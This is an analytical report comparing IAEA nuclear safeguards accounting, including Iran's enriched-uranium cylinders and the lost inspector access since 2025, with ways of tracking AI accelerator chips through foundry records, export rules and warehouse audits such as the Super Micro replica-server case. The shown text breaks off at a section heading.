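One particle is enough for a measurement, since it contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, 0.72 percent of these, or some 90 million, are uranium-235. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, can measure this proportion. Enrichment changes the proportion, but washing, burning or dissolving the uranium has almost no effect on it, so each particle shows how enriched its batch was. Particles of depleted uranium can also indicate enrichment, because every enrichment plant produces depleted uranium as a by-product.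 Uranium-236, which is almost absent in nature, indicates that the material has been in a reactor.

Laboratories have to examine the particles one by one. If a cloth picks up 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 60 percent, dissolving the sample would give an average of 0.78 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.72, a difference that is easy to overlook or explain away. Measuring each particle separately makes the enriched one unmistakable. At Tuwaitha, samples from 1991 contained uranium whose isotope ratios did not match anything Iraq had declared.

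In 2003 IAEA inspectors asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran renovated the building before allowing this, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with UF6. It blamed the most highly enriched particles on imported, second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later found that Pakistani components did explain most of them. Particles can show that a declaration is wrong, but not how much material was present, and they may have arrived on a piece of equipment.

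Traces can also outlast the activity by many years. In August 2020 Iran agreed to let inspectors into two places specified by the IAEA. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, recorded that they sampled one under the Additional Protocol within weeks and planned to visit the other that month. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, reports that samples from three sites in 2019 and 2020 contained traces of work abandoned in the early 2000s. Rauf adds that the inspectors thought Iran might have moved material and equipment elsewhere in 2003 and 2004. The missing objects included small UF6 cylinders that were heavily contaminated and possibly full.

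In May 2025 the IAEA reported on four locations where Iran had carried out nuclear work or kept material without declaring it. The report contained no evidence of a current secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on*. Sampling had shown that Iran's old declaration was incomplete, but not where the missing cylinders were.

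Environmental sampling works best on bulk material, which is also the hardest to account for. Gas, powder and solution escape from pipes and gloveboxes, so a secret bulk plant contaminates its surroundings. A welded fuel assembly sheds far less, and a sealed source should shed nothing. AI accelerators leave no comparable residue, so inspectors would have to find a hidden data centre from other signs, such as its electricity use.

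### Iran's cylinders before the strikes

Iran's enriched uranium had passed from bulk accounting to something close to item accounting. In an enrichment plant, uranium flows through thousands of centrifuges as UF6 gas. At the outlet, staff cool the gas until it freezes inside a cylinder, then weigh the cylinder. Inspectors can sample the contents to determine the enrichment. Once inspectors have measured and sealed the cylinder, they can count it as a single item for as long as the seal holds.

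Highly enriched uranium goes into small cylinders, about 1 m long and 12 cm across, because too much in one place could start a chain reaction. According to Rauf, the IAEA has a count of Iran's tagged cylinders from late May and early June 2025, sorted by quantity and enrichment.

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the stock on the day the attacks began. Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 9,040.5 kg was in the form of UF6:

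| Enrichment | Uranium in UF6 | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |

The last column uses 25 kg of uranium-235 for the top two rows and 75 kg for the others. Its first figure agrees with Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, which reports that the 60 percent stock would be enough for 10 nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

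Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The other 8 kg is an estimate based on Iran's declarations and the plants' past output. The stock had grown by 32.3 kg since 17 May, or about 1.2 kg a day, so the unverified 8 kg was about a week's production. On the day before the strikes, the uncertainty in the most sensitive part of the account was less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

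### Access since June 2025

On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. The IAEA replied that Iran must declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Iran has not told the IAEA what the special measures were.

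IAEA inspectors then returned to some facilities. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that by 11 November, Iran counted 11 inspections since late August, all at facilities that the strikes had not damaged. On 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding information about the stockpile, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

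The agency has since used satellite images to monitor Iran's nuclear sites. In February 2026 it told Iran that the images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Iran replied that the site had been illegally attacked. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1–3 June. Later that month, after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

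They have not done so at the bombed sites. In its latest report on Iran, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA called the lack of information about the uranium and of access to verify it "a matter of serious proliferation concern" (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). It also urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two days later, Iran's foreign ministry replied that cooperation would not improve under present conditions and accused the agency of failing to name the attacks as the main cause of the disruption (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026).

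Grossi told the board the following week that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) also quotes a joint statement in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany said the agency had lost continuity of knowledge for a year and a half. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by the time of the board meeting it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months.

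### What happens to the item account

The list of cylinders is still a valid record of June 2025, but the IAEA can no longer infer their current contents from it. Someone could have moved a cylinder, fed its contents into centrifuges for further enrichment, or refilled it with natural uranium and left the tag in place. The attacks could have ruptured some cylinders. An intact seal would rule out some of these possibilities, but an inspector has to be at the cylinder to examine the seal.

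The evidence that most of the stock survived is therefore indirect. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA thought a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. Vehicles at the entrance could have been there to guard the site, make repairs or remove material. The IAEA had warned Iran in January that without reports and access it would be unable to rule out diversion of declared material, and in June it reported that it could not give the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

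The loss of access has damaged the accounting of centrifuges more than that of uranium. Inspectors can compare whatever uranium they find with a measured quantity from June 2025. They had counted more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in the three plants they could visit, but had not seen the workshops that make them since February 2021. If inspectors found 500 centrifuges in a warehouse, they could not tell whether Iran had made 500 or 5,000 since then. Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the agency says it will never be able to restore continuity of knowledge for the production and stock of centrifuges. A new count would give a new starting inventory but would not fill the gap in the production record.

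### What it would take to rebuild it

Iran would first have to submit the special report that its safeguards agreement already requires on what happened to the material and the plants. Inspectors would then have to visit each location, match the cylinders to the June 2025 list, examine the seals, weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and apply new seals.

Checking the stock would be a small job if the cylinders are intact. Rauf estimates that the 60 percent uranium would fit in 16 or more cylinders. If there are 16, each would contain about 16.5 kg of uranium-235, two would hold a significant quantity, and the sampling formula would require 11 checks for a 90 percent chance of detection. Cylinders of this size usually hold no more than about 25 kg of UF6, and at that limit there would be 27 cylinders and 15 checks. Inspectors would want to check all of them anyway. One truck could carry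 this few cylinders, which makes the stock hard to track by satellite.

If cylinders were damaged, inspectors would have to return to bulk measurement. Staff would have to recover uranium from rubble, amid unexploded bombs and toxic compounds, and estimate what they could not recover. If 100 kg of uranium-235 were spread through debris and inspectors could measure it to within 25 percent, the uncertainty the IAEA expects for a separate waste store, σMUF would be 25 kg, a full significant quantity. A shortfall would have to reach about 82 kg to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Iran could attribute a missing cylinder to the bombing, much as the operator of a reprocessing plant can attribute missing plutonium to waste. Rauf suggests that the IAEA's safeguards and safety teams help Iranian staff sort the material and reconstruct the material balance areas, so that inspectors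 see the evidence before anyone clears it away.

A restored material balance would still cover only what Iran had declared. On 12 June 2025 Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Since Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, inspectors have had no complementary access to take samples elsewhere. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that there is no undeclared material in Iran until the country applies the protocol again.

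### Missing, unlisted and out of reach

Iraq and Iran show that "unaccounted for" is too vague a description for objects, because it can cover three situations that call for different remedies.

| Situation | Nuclear example | What inspectors have | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An item on a known list is missing | A fuel rod lost at Millstone, once staff had found the old records | Its identity, last recorded place and last holder | Finding it, or tracing what the last holder did with it |
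| An item was never listed | Uranium from Iraq's calutrons | No record of the object | Evidence from outside the holder's accounts |
| A listed item is out of reach | Iran's cylinders of 60 percent uranium | A list that was accurate on a certain date | Access, followed by a new check of identity and contents |

An item can move from one row to another. When inspectors return to Iran, they will find that each cylinder they could not reach is present, altered or missing. A long absence of inspectors also gives the holder time to produce items that are not on any list, as with the centrifuges.

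For accelerators, the first situation would be a server that an auditor does not find in the warehouse where the seller's records place it. In the second, a company would leave a whole data centre out of its declaration. In the third, an owner would submit serial numbers but refuse a visit, so the auditor could not tell whether the chips were in the racks or had been sold months earlier. Reading the numbers remotely might help, if the owner could not copy the response or relay it from somewhere else.

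Whether an item counts as missing or unlisted also depends on whose list the inspector uses. Iraq could extract uranium from its own phosphate ore and build its own calutrons, so no supplier had records of the enriched product. The makers and sellers of an undeclared accelerator usually have records of it, and if inspectors can see those records, the chip counts as a listed item that is missing.

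## From wafer to serial number: the chip factory's records

The factory that makes an accelerator's die keeps the first independent record of it. That factory usually belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to the draft-treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It. If TSMC's records are complete, an owner who omits a chip from a declaration can still hide its location but not its existence.

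### The stages of production

A foundry starts with blank silicon wafers 300 mm across and processes them in lots, usually of 25. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer over several months. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) puts the number of steps at more than 1,400, each of which the factory must be able to trace for every wafer. Siemens, which sells traceability software, warns that gaps can appear in the records when staff split a lot. At this stage, each die is identified only by its position on a numbered wafer.

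A test machine then touches the contacts of every die with fine needles and records whether the circuit works. It also writes the electronic chip ID (ECID), which gives the die its own number from then on. The working dies go to a packaging plant, which may belong to another company. An interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring, holds them and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's H100 has one large logic die. According to the research group Epoch AI, its successor, Blackwell, has two, along with eight stacks of memory.

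| Stage | What there is to count | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | Wafers, in lots | Lot and wafer numbers |
| Wafer test | Dies still joined in a wafer | Position on the wafer, then the electronic chip ID |
| Packaging | Logic dies and memory on one base | The ID of each logic die, plus any marking on the package |
| Board assembly | Modules or cards | Serial number |
| Server assembly | Servers, often with eight modules | Chassis number, plus the module numbers |

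Packaging resembles the rebatching of fuel rods, because several items leave the account and one new item enters it. Unless the packaging plant records which dies went into which package, nobody can trace a module's serial number back to the wafer. The equipment maker Onto Innovation points out that until a part has a physical marker, tracing its origin depends entirely on accurate bookkeeping.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other manufacturers and needs its own entries. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) allege in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that suppliers sent non-functional chips packaged with HBM to China after the United States restricted exports of the memory. These dummy chips would have hidden a shipment of valuable material, whereas a dummy fuel assembly hides the fact that such material is missing.

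### The number inside the die

The ID typically gives the lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on the wafer. A tester might write the equivalent of "lot 4712, wafer 9, column 5, row 3", which is unique as long as the foundry does not reuse lot numbers. The engineering standard IEEE 1149.1-2013 set the general format. According to Electronic Products & Technology (2017), manufacturers use the ID to trace failures in finished systems back to the fabrication process. They therefore have a commercial reason to keep the records accurate, even without inspections.

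The number is stored in electronic fuses, tiny links that the tester either blows or leaves intact. An inspector can read it without opening the chip's package by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board, as Naci Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The die needs power while the inspector reads it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*. Checking a crate of loose modules would therefore take much longer than scanning the labels on their boxes.

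A blown fuse cannot be restored. If an intact fuse stands for 0 and a blown one for 1, someone with electrical access could change 0101 to 0111, 1101 or 1111, but not to 0100. A smuggler could alter a serial number this way, but the altered number would probably match no chip on the foundry's list, which would alert an inspector.

Writing a chosen number is much harder. A forger would have to strip away the package, rebuild the links with a focused ion beam (an instrument that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale), and repackage the die. Cankaya argues that laboratories could detect this from surface damage and traces of acid, but found no published work demonstrating the acid test on tampered chips. Even if the forgery escaped detection, the forger would have to repeat the process for thousands of dies.

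The fuses offer less protection against copying. A manufacturer can write any number into a new die's blank fuses, including one that already belongs to another chip. Forging an H100 this way would require a foundry able to make the whole processor, so the risk is small. Finding the same number in two places would also expose the copy. A larger limitation is that not every chip has such an ID. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* describes these IDs as established in complex devices such as processors but far from universal.

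### Counting wafers and counting dies

A speck of dust or a flaw in one of the layers can ruin a die, so nobody knows a wafer's yield, the percentage of its dies that work, until the wafer test. This uncertainty makes the early stages of chip manufacture resemble a bulk process, even though each wafer is a solid object with a number.

Large dies suffer most. Epoch AI puts the maximum size of a logic die at about 850 square millimetres. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by that figure gives 83, but rectangles do not fill a circle, so only about 60 fit. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially as the area of the die grows:

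yield = e^(−A × d)

A is the area of the die and d is the number of defects per unit of area. For the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, the formula gives a yield of 61 percent at 0.06 defects per square centimetre, or about 42 per wafer. At 0.07, or about 49 per wafer, the yield is 57 percent, nearly five percentage points lower before rounding.

Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers for an accelerator with one such die, at 60 candidate dies per wafer. If the true yield is 60 percent, 360,000 of the 600,000 candidates work. An inspector who can count only the wafers has to estimate the yield, perhaps from similar products, and might know it to within a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, or 18,000 dies. The foundry could divert 18,000 working dies and report a yield of 57 percent without arousing suspicion.

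The calculation for σMUF at a reprocessing plant applies here too. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the inspector would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached 3.29 × 18,000, or about 59,000 dies. Those dies would fill about 7,400 servers with eight accelerators each. Chance variation contributes very little to the uncertainty. If dies fail independently, the number of working dies has a standard deviation of only about 380, the square root of 600,000 × 0.6 × 0.4. The rest comes from not knowing the true yield. An error in the assumed yield shifts the estimate for every wafer in the same direction, as a badly calibrated tank gauge shifts every reading.

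A log of every die removes this uncertainty. It has one line for each of the 600,000 positions, with the lot, wafer, coordinates and test result. The foundry must then account for every die as shipped, in stock, rejected or broken. The inspector can calculate the yield from the log, which shows that 360,000 of the 600,000 dies passed, instead of assuming it.

Dishonest staff could still mark working dies as failures and sell them, which is the chip industry's equivalent of overstating measured discards. If the foundry keeps its rejects, inspectors can check for this with a small sample. If 18,000 of the 240,000 supposed rejects were missing, then under the sampling formula inspectors would need to pick 31 entries at random and ask to see the dies to have a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If the foundry has already destroyed its rejects, inspectors can rely only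 on its statement or a recording of the original test.

Designers build spare processing cores into chips so that a die with a small defect can still be sold. A die rejected for one product may also work in a weaker one. The log therefore has to record what happened to each reject, because "failed" may mean only that the die missed the specification for the best model.

Wafers that staff never entered in the log are harder to detect. To look for them, inspectors would need to compare the log with purchases of blank wafers and the records of the machines that process wafers. Some treaty proposals include monitoring of chip plants for this sort of reason.

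### A fingerprint of the list

A log is useful as evidence only if nobody can edit it later. Cankaya notes that in August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, some of them current or former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's 2 nm process. Someone with similar access could help smugglers by deleting the records of diverted chips. Cankaya therefore proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of chip IDs while keeping the list secret.

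The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one character gives a very different one. In practice nobody can find another text that produces the same string.

A Merkle tree applies this function to a whole list. For four chips, A to D, TSMC would hash each ID, join the hashes of A and B and hash the result, and do the same for C and D. It would then join the two new hashes and hash the result. Altering or deleting any of the four IDs would change this final hash, called the root. TSMC would publish a new root with each batch of chips, without saying how many the batch contained.

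The tree also lets TSMC prove that one chip is on the list without revealing the others. To prove this for chip A, it would hand over A's ID, the hash of B and the joint hash of C and D. Anyone could use these to recompute the root and compare it with the published one. For ten million chips, the proof would need 24 hashes, less than a kilobyte. Certificate Transparency, a public log that helps browsers detect fraudulent website certificates, has used the same structure since 2013.

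Once TSMC has published the root, it cannot change the list undetected, because an inspector with permission to see the full list could recompute the root and compare it with the published one. The list would also provide an independent total, which holders' declarations cannot. If TSMC had recorded five million accelerator dies and owners and scrap records together accounted for 4.8 million, 200,000 would be unaccounted for, and the inspector would have their identifying numbers.

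The fingerprint would not show where those 200,000 went, because a list of IDs covers only manufacture. Finding a missing chip also requires records of each sale. Cankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which every company that handles a chip signs the chip's ID when passing it on. That would extend the record from the foundry to the data centre if every company took part.

The fingerprint also cannot show that the list was accurate when TSMC made it. If staff left 10,000 dies out before publication, the fingerprint would still match the incomplete list. Cankaya considers this scenario contrived, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much interest in them. That argument is persuasive for accelerators already in use but less so for future production, because once inspectors rely on the list, a cheat has a reason to keep dies off it. For future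 chips, inspectors would also need wafer counts and inspections of rejects.

Cankaya also infers that TSMC has the records, based on the standard's age and the records' value to the factory, but cites no confirmation from the company. The proposal covers only TSMC, so chips from Samsung, Intel or Chinese foundries would need their own fingerprints.

### The dies that Sophgo ordered

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die in the Ascend 910B, an accelerator made by the Chinese technology company Huawei. Huawei has been on a US export blacklist since 2019. The die matched one that a Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, had ordered, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any link with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B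 shipments*. Late in its term the Biden administration moved to put Sophgo on the same blacklist, according to PhoneArena's *Chinese firm whose chip was found in Huawei's AI processor*.

In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that government officials had told it TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Six months later, Patel and colleagues at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated the number at more than 2.9 million.

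The estimates differ by 900,000 dies, though TSMC must know how many it shipped. The number of accelerators is less certain, since the 910B contains one die and the later 910C contains two. Before packaging losses, 2.9 million dies would be enough for 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so TSMC would have processed at least 36,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies, and more if some dies failed.

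TSMC made these dies to order, so nobody needed to hide them among the yield losses, and its production account presumably balanced. The record misstated the end user. An ID in each die could have shortened the investigation by letting TSMC look up the lot and find the customer, but only after someone had obtained a Huawei accelerator and opened it.

### Checking the chip or checking the customer

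In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, responded to the problem with its foundry due-diligence rule. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the rule as a way to help foundries and packaging companies comply with export law. The rule told these companies to presume that a logic chip made with a 16/14 nm-class or finer process was a controlled data-centre chip, which moved the burden of proof to the exporter.

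WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption. An approved or authorised designer could attest that the chip's performance was below the limit. The foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and verify its transistor count. An approved packaging company could also verify the count. According to a South Korean press report, 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the basic limit was 30 billion transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion.

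A chip's transistor count doesn't show who will use it or how many other chips will be used with it. According to the same report, the United States wanted to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from dividing an AI processor into chips that each stayed under the limit. A buyer of radioactive sources can similarly avoid the American register by buying several weak ones.

The United States closed the two transistor-counting routes to many designers on 19 November 2026. The change gives the government oversight of companies that use chip plants in third countries, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It covers designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also covers designers whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries, according to Morrison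 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These designers now need approved or authorised status. Otherwise, their chips need an export licence unless an exception applies.

TSMC halted affected orders at 16 nm and below within a day unless the customer had a licence, according to sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still order 28 and 40 nm chips without HBM or advanced packaging. One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers could use TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect. The US list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no company from mainland China.

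Under the new rule, an order like Sophgo's would need a licence because the designer is Chinese, even if nobody suspected a connection with Huawei. This improves on a check that required the foundry to detect a customer's deception. A front company registered in Europe with a concealed owner could still avoid the licence requirement. TSMC has therefore told staff to examine customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan.

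In 2025, after the first due-diligence rule, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to get TSMC to make network switches and data-centre processors. They were not certain, and these chips were not accelerators, but each such order would free capacity at Chinese plants for accelerator dies.

### Accelerators made in China

TSMC's records do not cover those plants. The largest producer of advanced logic chips among them is SMIC, a Shanghai foundry that makes dies for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, which is about 23 million H100-equivalents.

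Huawei's share of the Chinese market is much larger. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The company conceded that figures for Nvidia's share there are hard to collect.

SMIC presumably keeps a log of its dies, since it needs one to improve its yields, but outsiders cannot see it. They have to estimate the yield and how many wafers SMIC uses for accelerators. Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2026 SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. One percent of that capacity is 7,200 wafers a year. If each wafer held 140 of the 400-square-millimetre dies used in Huawei's Ascend 950 and 40 percent of them worked, SMIC would get about 400,000 working dies, enough for 200,000 accelerators with two dies each. An analyst who misjudged the share of this capacity used for accelerators by one percentage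 point would therefore be wrong by more than a tenth of Huawei's estimated production.

Epoch AI avoids this difficulty by starting from the memory, which it considers the scarcer component. Its estimate for 2026 is the sum of what each source of memory could support:

| Model | Source of memory | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
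| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

IAEA analysts use similar reasoning when they ask whether a country's uranium supply fits its declared reactors. The method works only while chipmakers cannot do without the scarce component. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they thought slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models. But the 950PR, which Huawei was mass-producing by early 2026, apparently uses slower memory, and it accounts for 750,000 chips, half of Epoch AI's total. The other half is consistent with the prediction, but an inspector who relied on HBM alone would have missed the 950PRs.

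For a time, TSMC's records could have helped to check these figures, because many of Huawei's accelerators contained TSMC dies that Huawei had stockpiled. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up those dies in 2026. If so, new Ascends would contain no TSMC logic dies from 2027, and TSMC's records could not help to identify them or to show that any were missing from a declaration.

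## Exported servers counted in warehouses: the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

A chip factory's records can show that an accelerator exists, but after the sale someone has to visit the buyer to find out where it is. For exported accelerators, the seller's compliance staff and US officials make these visits. Each visit is an item count, in which the shipping records are the book inventory and whatever the visitors find in the buyer's warehouse or data centre is the physical inventory. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that auditors counted worthless copies. In the Megaspeed case, nobody has published a count that covers everything the buyer imported.

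### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia accelerators to China. Two worked for Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran its Taiwan office. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

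The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. According to the allegations, Super Micro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and Company-1 had a logistics firm send them on to China without the required licence, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

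If the allegations are true, the sales were genuine, and Super Micro's records probably described each server correctly. The conspirators allegedly used false documents to hide who the real customers were, and later used thousands of non-working replicas to hide that the servers were gone.

Super Micro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers during a check in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China and the team was looking at replicas. They also say one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. In December, a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect Company-1's purchases. Sun and another broker allegedly set out some of the same replicas and put serial-number labels on them the day before. Sun allegedly answered the officer's questions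 while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Prosecutors describe the December display as an attempt to pass the inspection and do not say whether it succeeded.

The evidence that prosecutors have made public includes surveillance footage and the defendants' messages, but nothing from either count. The footage shows the work on the labels, and the Department of Justice published still images from it. In the messages, the defendants discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep the scheme from compliance staff.

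### What Sun has admitted

Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists the four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the country, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the charges announced in March. According to EconoTimes, a plea agreement dated 12 November requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The court will sentence Sun on 8 September 2027.

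The plea establishes that Sun took part in these conspiracies, but not that anyone else is guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang remains at large. Until a court has tested the evidence, the $2.5 billion, the $510 million and the account of who directed the purchases remain allegations.

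### Why the count found nothing wrong

If the books listed 2,107 servers at the warehouse, the August count would have matched them exactly, which is the ideal result in item accounting. The count would have matched even though, according to the prosecutors, none of the real servers were in the building.

A serial-number label identifies an object if nobody has moved the label, but it does not show whether the object has been altered. In safeguards terms, the replicas were gross defects, which are the easiest kind to detect if the inspector uses a test that a dummy would fail. At a spent-fuel pool, inspectors use a Cerenkov viewer for this. The equivalent for a server would be to power it on, read the electronic chip IDs of its accelerators and compare them with the manufacturer's list.

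The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of such tests. Suppose one server in ten had been a replica, or 211 of the 2,107, and the auditors accepted a 5 percent chance of missing them all. They would have needed:

n = 2,107 × (1 − 0.05^(1/211)) = 29.7

That is 30 tests. To find a single replica among 2,107 servers with the same confidence, they would have needed 2,002. The more replicas there are, the fewer tests it takes:

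| Replicas among the 2,107 servers | Working tests needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Chance of finding one by reading all 2,107 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,002 | None |
| 21 (1 percent) | About 280 | None |
| 211 (10 percent) | About 30 | None |
| 1,054 (half) | 5 | None |
| All 2,107 | 1 | None |

The last two rows use the exact calculation, because the formula overestimates the number of tests needed when a large share of the items are defective. Prosecutors say there were thousands of dummies, so the situation in August was probably close to the bottom row, and testing whether one or two randomly chosen servers worked would have exposed it.

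The last column follows from the same reasoning. If a test recognises a replica with probability p, n tests miss all D replicas with probability of roughly (1 − p × n/N)^D. When the test is checking a label that somebody has transferred or copied, p is zero, so any number of tests will miss every replica. A crude test that sometimes works is far better. If weighing a box exposed a replica only half the time, 60 weighings would be as good as the 30 working tests.

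Testing 30 servers at an hour each would take about four person-days, less than the five to eight that the IAEA's model plan allowed for the annual inventory of a power reactor. The warehouse would need a suitable power supply. Some genuine servers would fail to start, so the auditors would have to open any server that didn't start and look inside. They would also have to pick the servers themselves, because 30 working machines chosen by the holder would prove very little about the rest.

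Seals alone would not have solved the problem. If the auditors had sealed the boxes in August without testing the contents, an intact seal in December would only have shown that the same replicas were still inside. Continuity of knowledge preserves the result of the first verification, including any mistake in it. A seal would have been useful earlier, when Super Micro handed over servers it knew to be real.

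Prosecutors give the purchases in dollars and the audit counted servers, so comparing the two requires assuming a price. At $400,000 for a server with eight accelerators, $2.5 billion would buy about 6,250 servers, and a count of 2,107 would cover about a third of them. If the servers cost less, the share would be smaller. Even if the auditors had tested every machine in the warehouse and found it genuine, they might have had thousands more to locate.

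The idle servers were also suspicious because accelerators lose value quickly and earn money only when they run, whereas fresh nuclear fuel can sit in a store for months without raising questions. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight accelerators, the warehouse would have contained 16,856. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost about $800,000 a day in lost rent. A buyer can have an innocent reason for this, such as a data centre that is behind schedule, and an auditor can check that by asking to see the building site.

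### Taiwan: 74 servers out of 130

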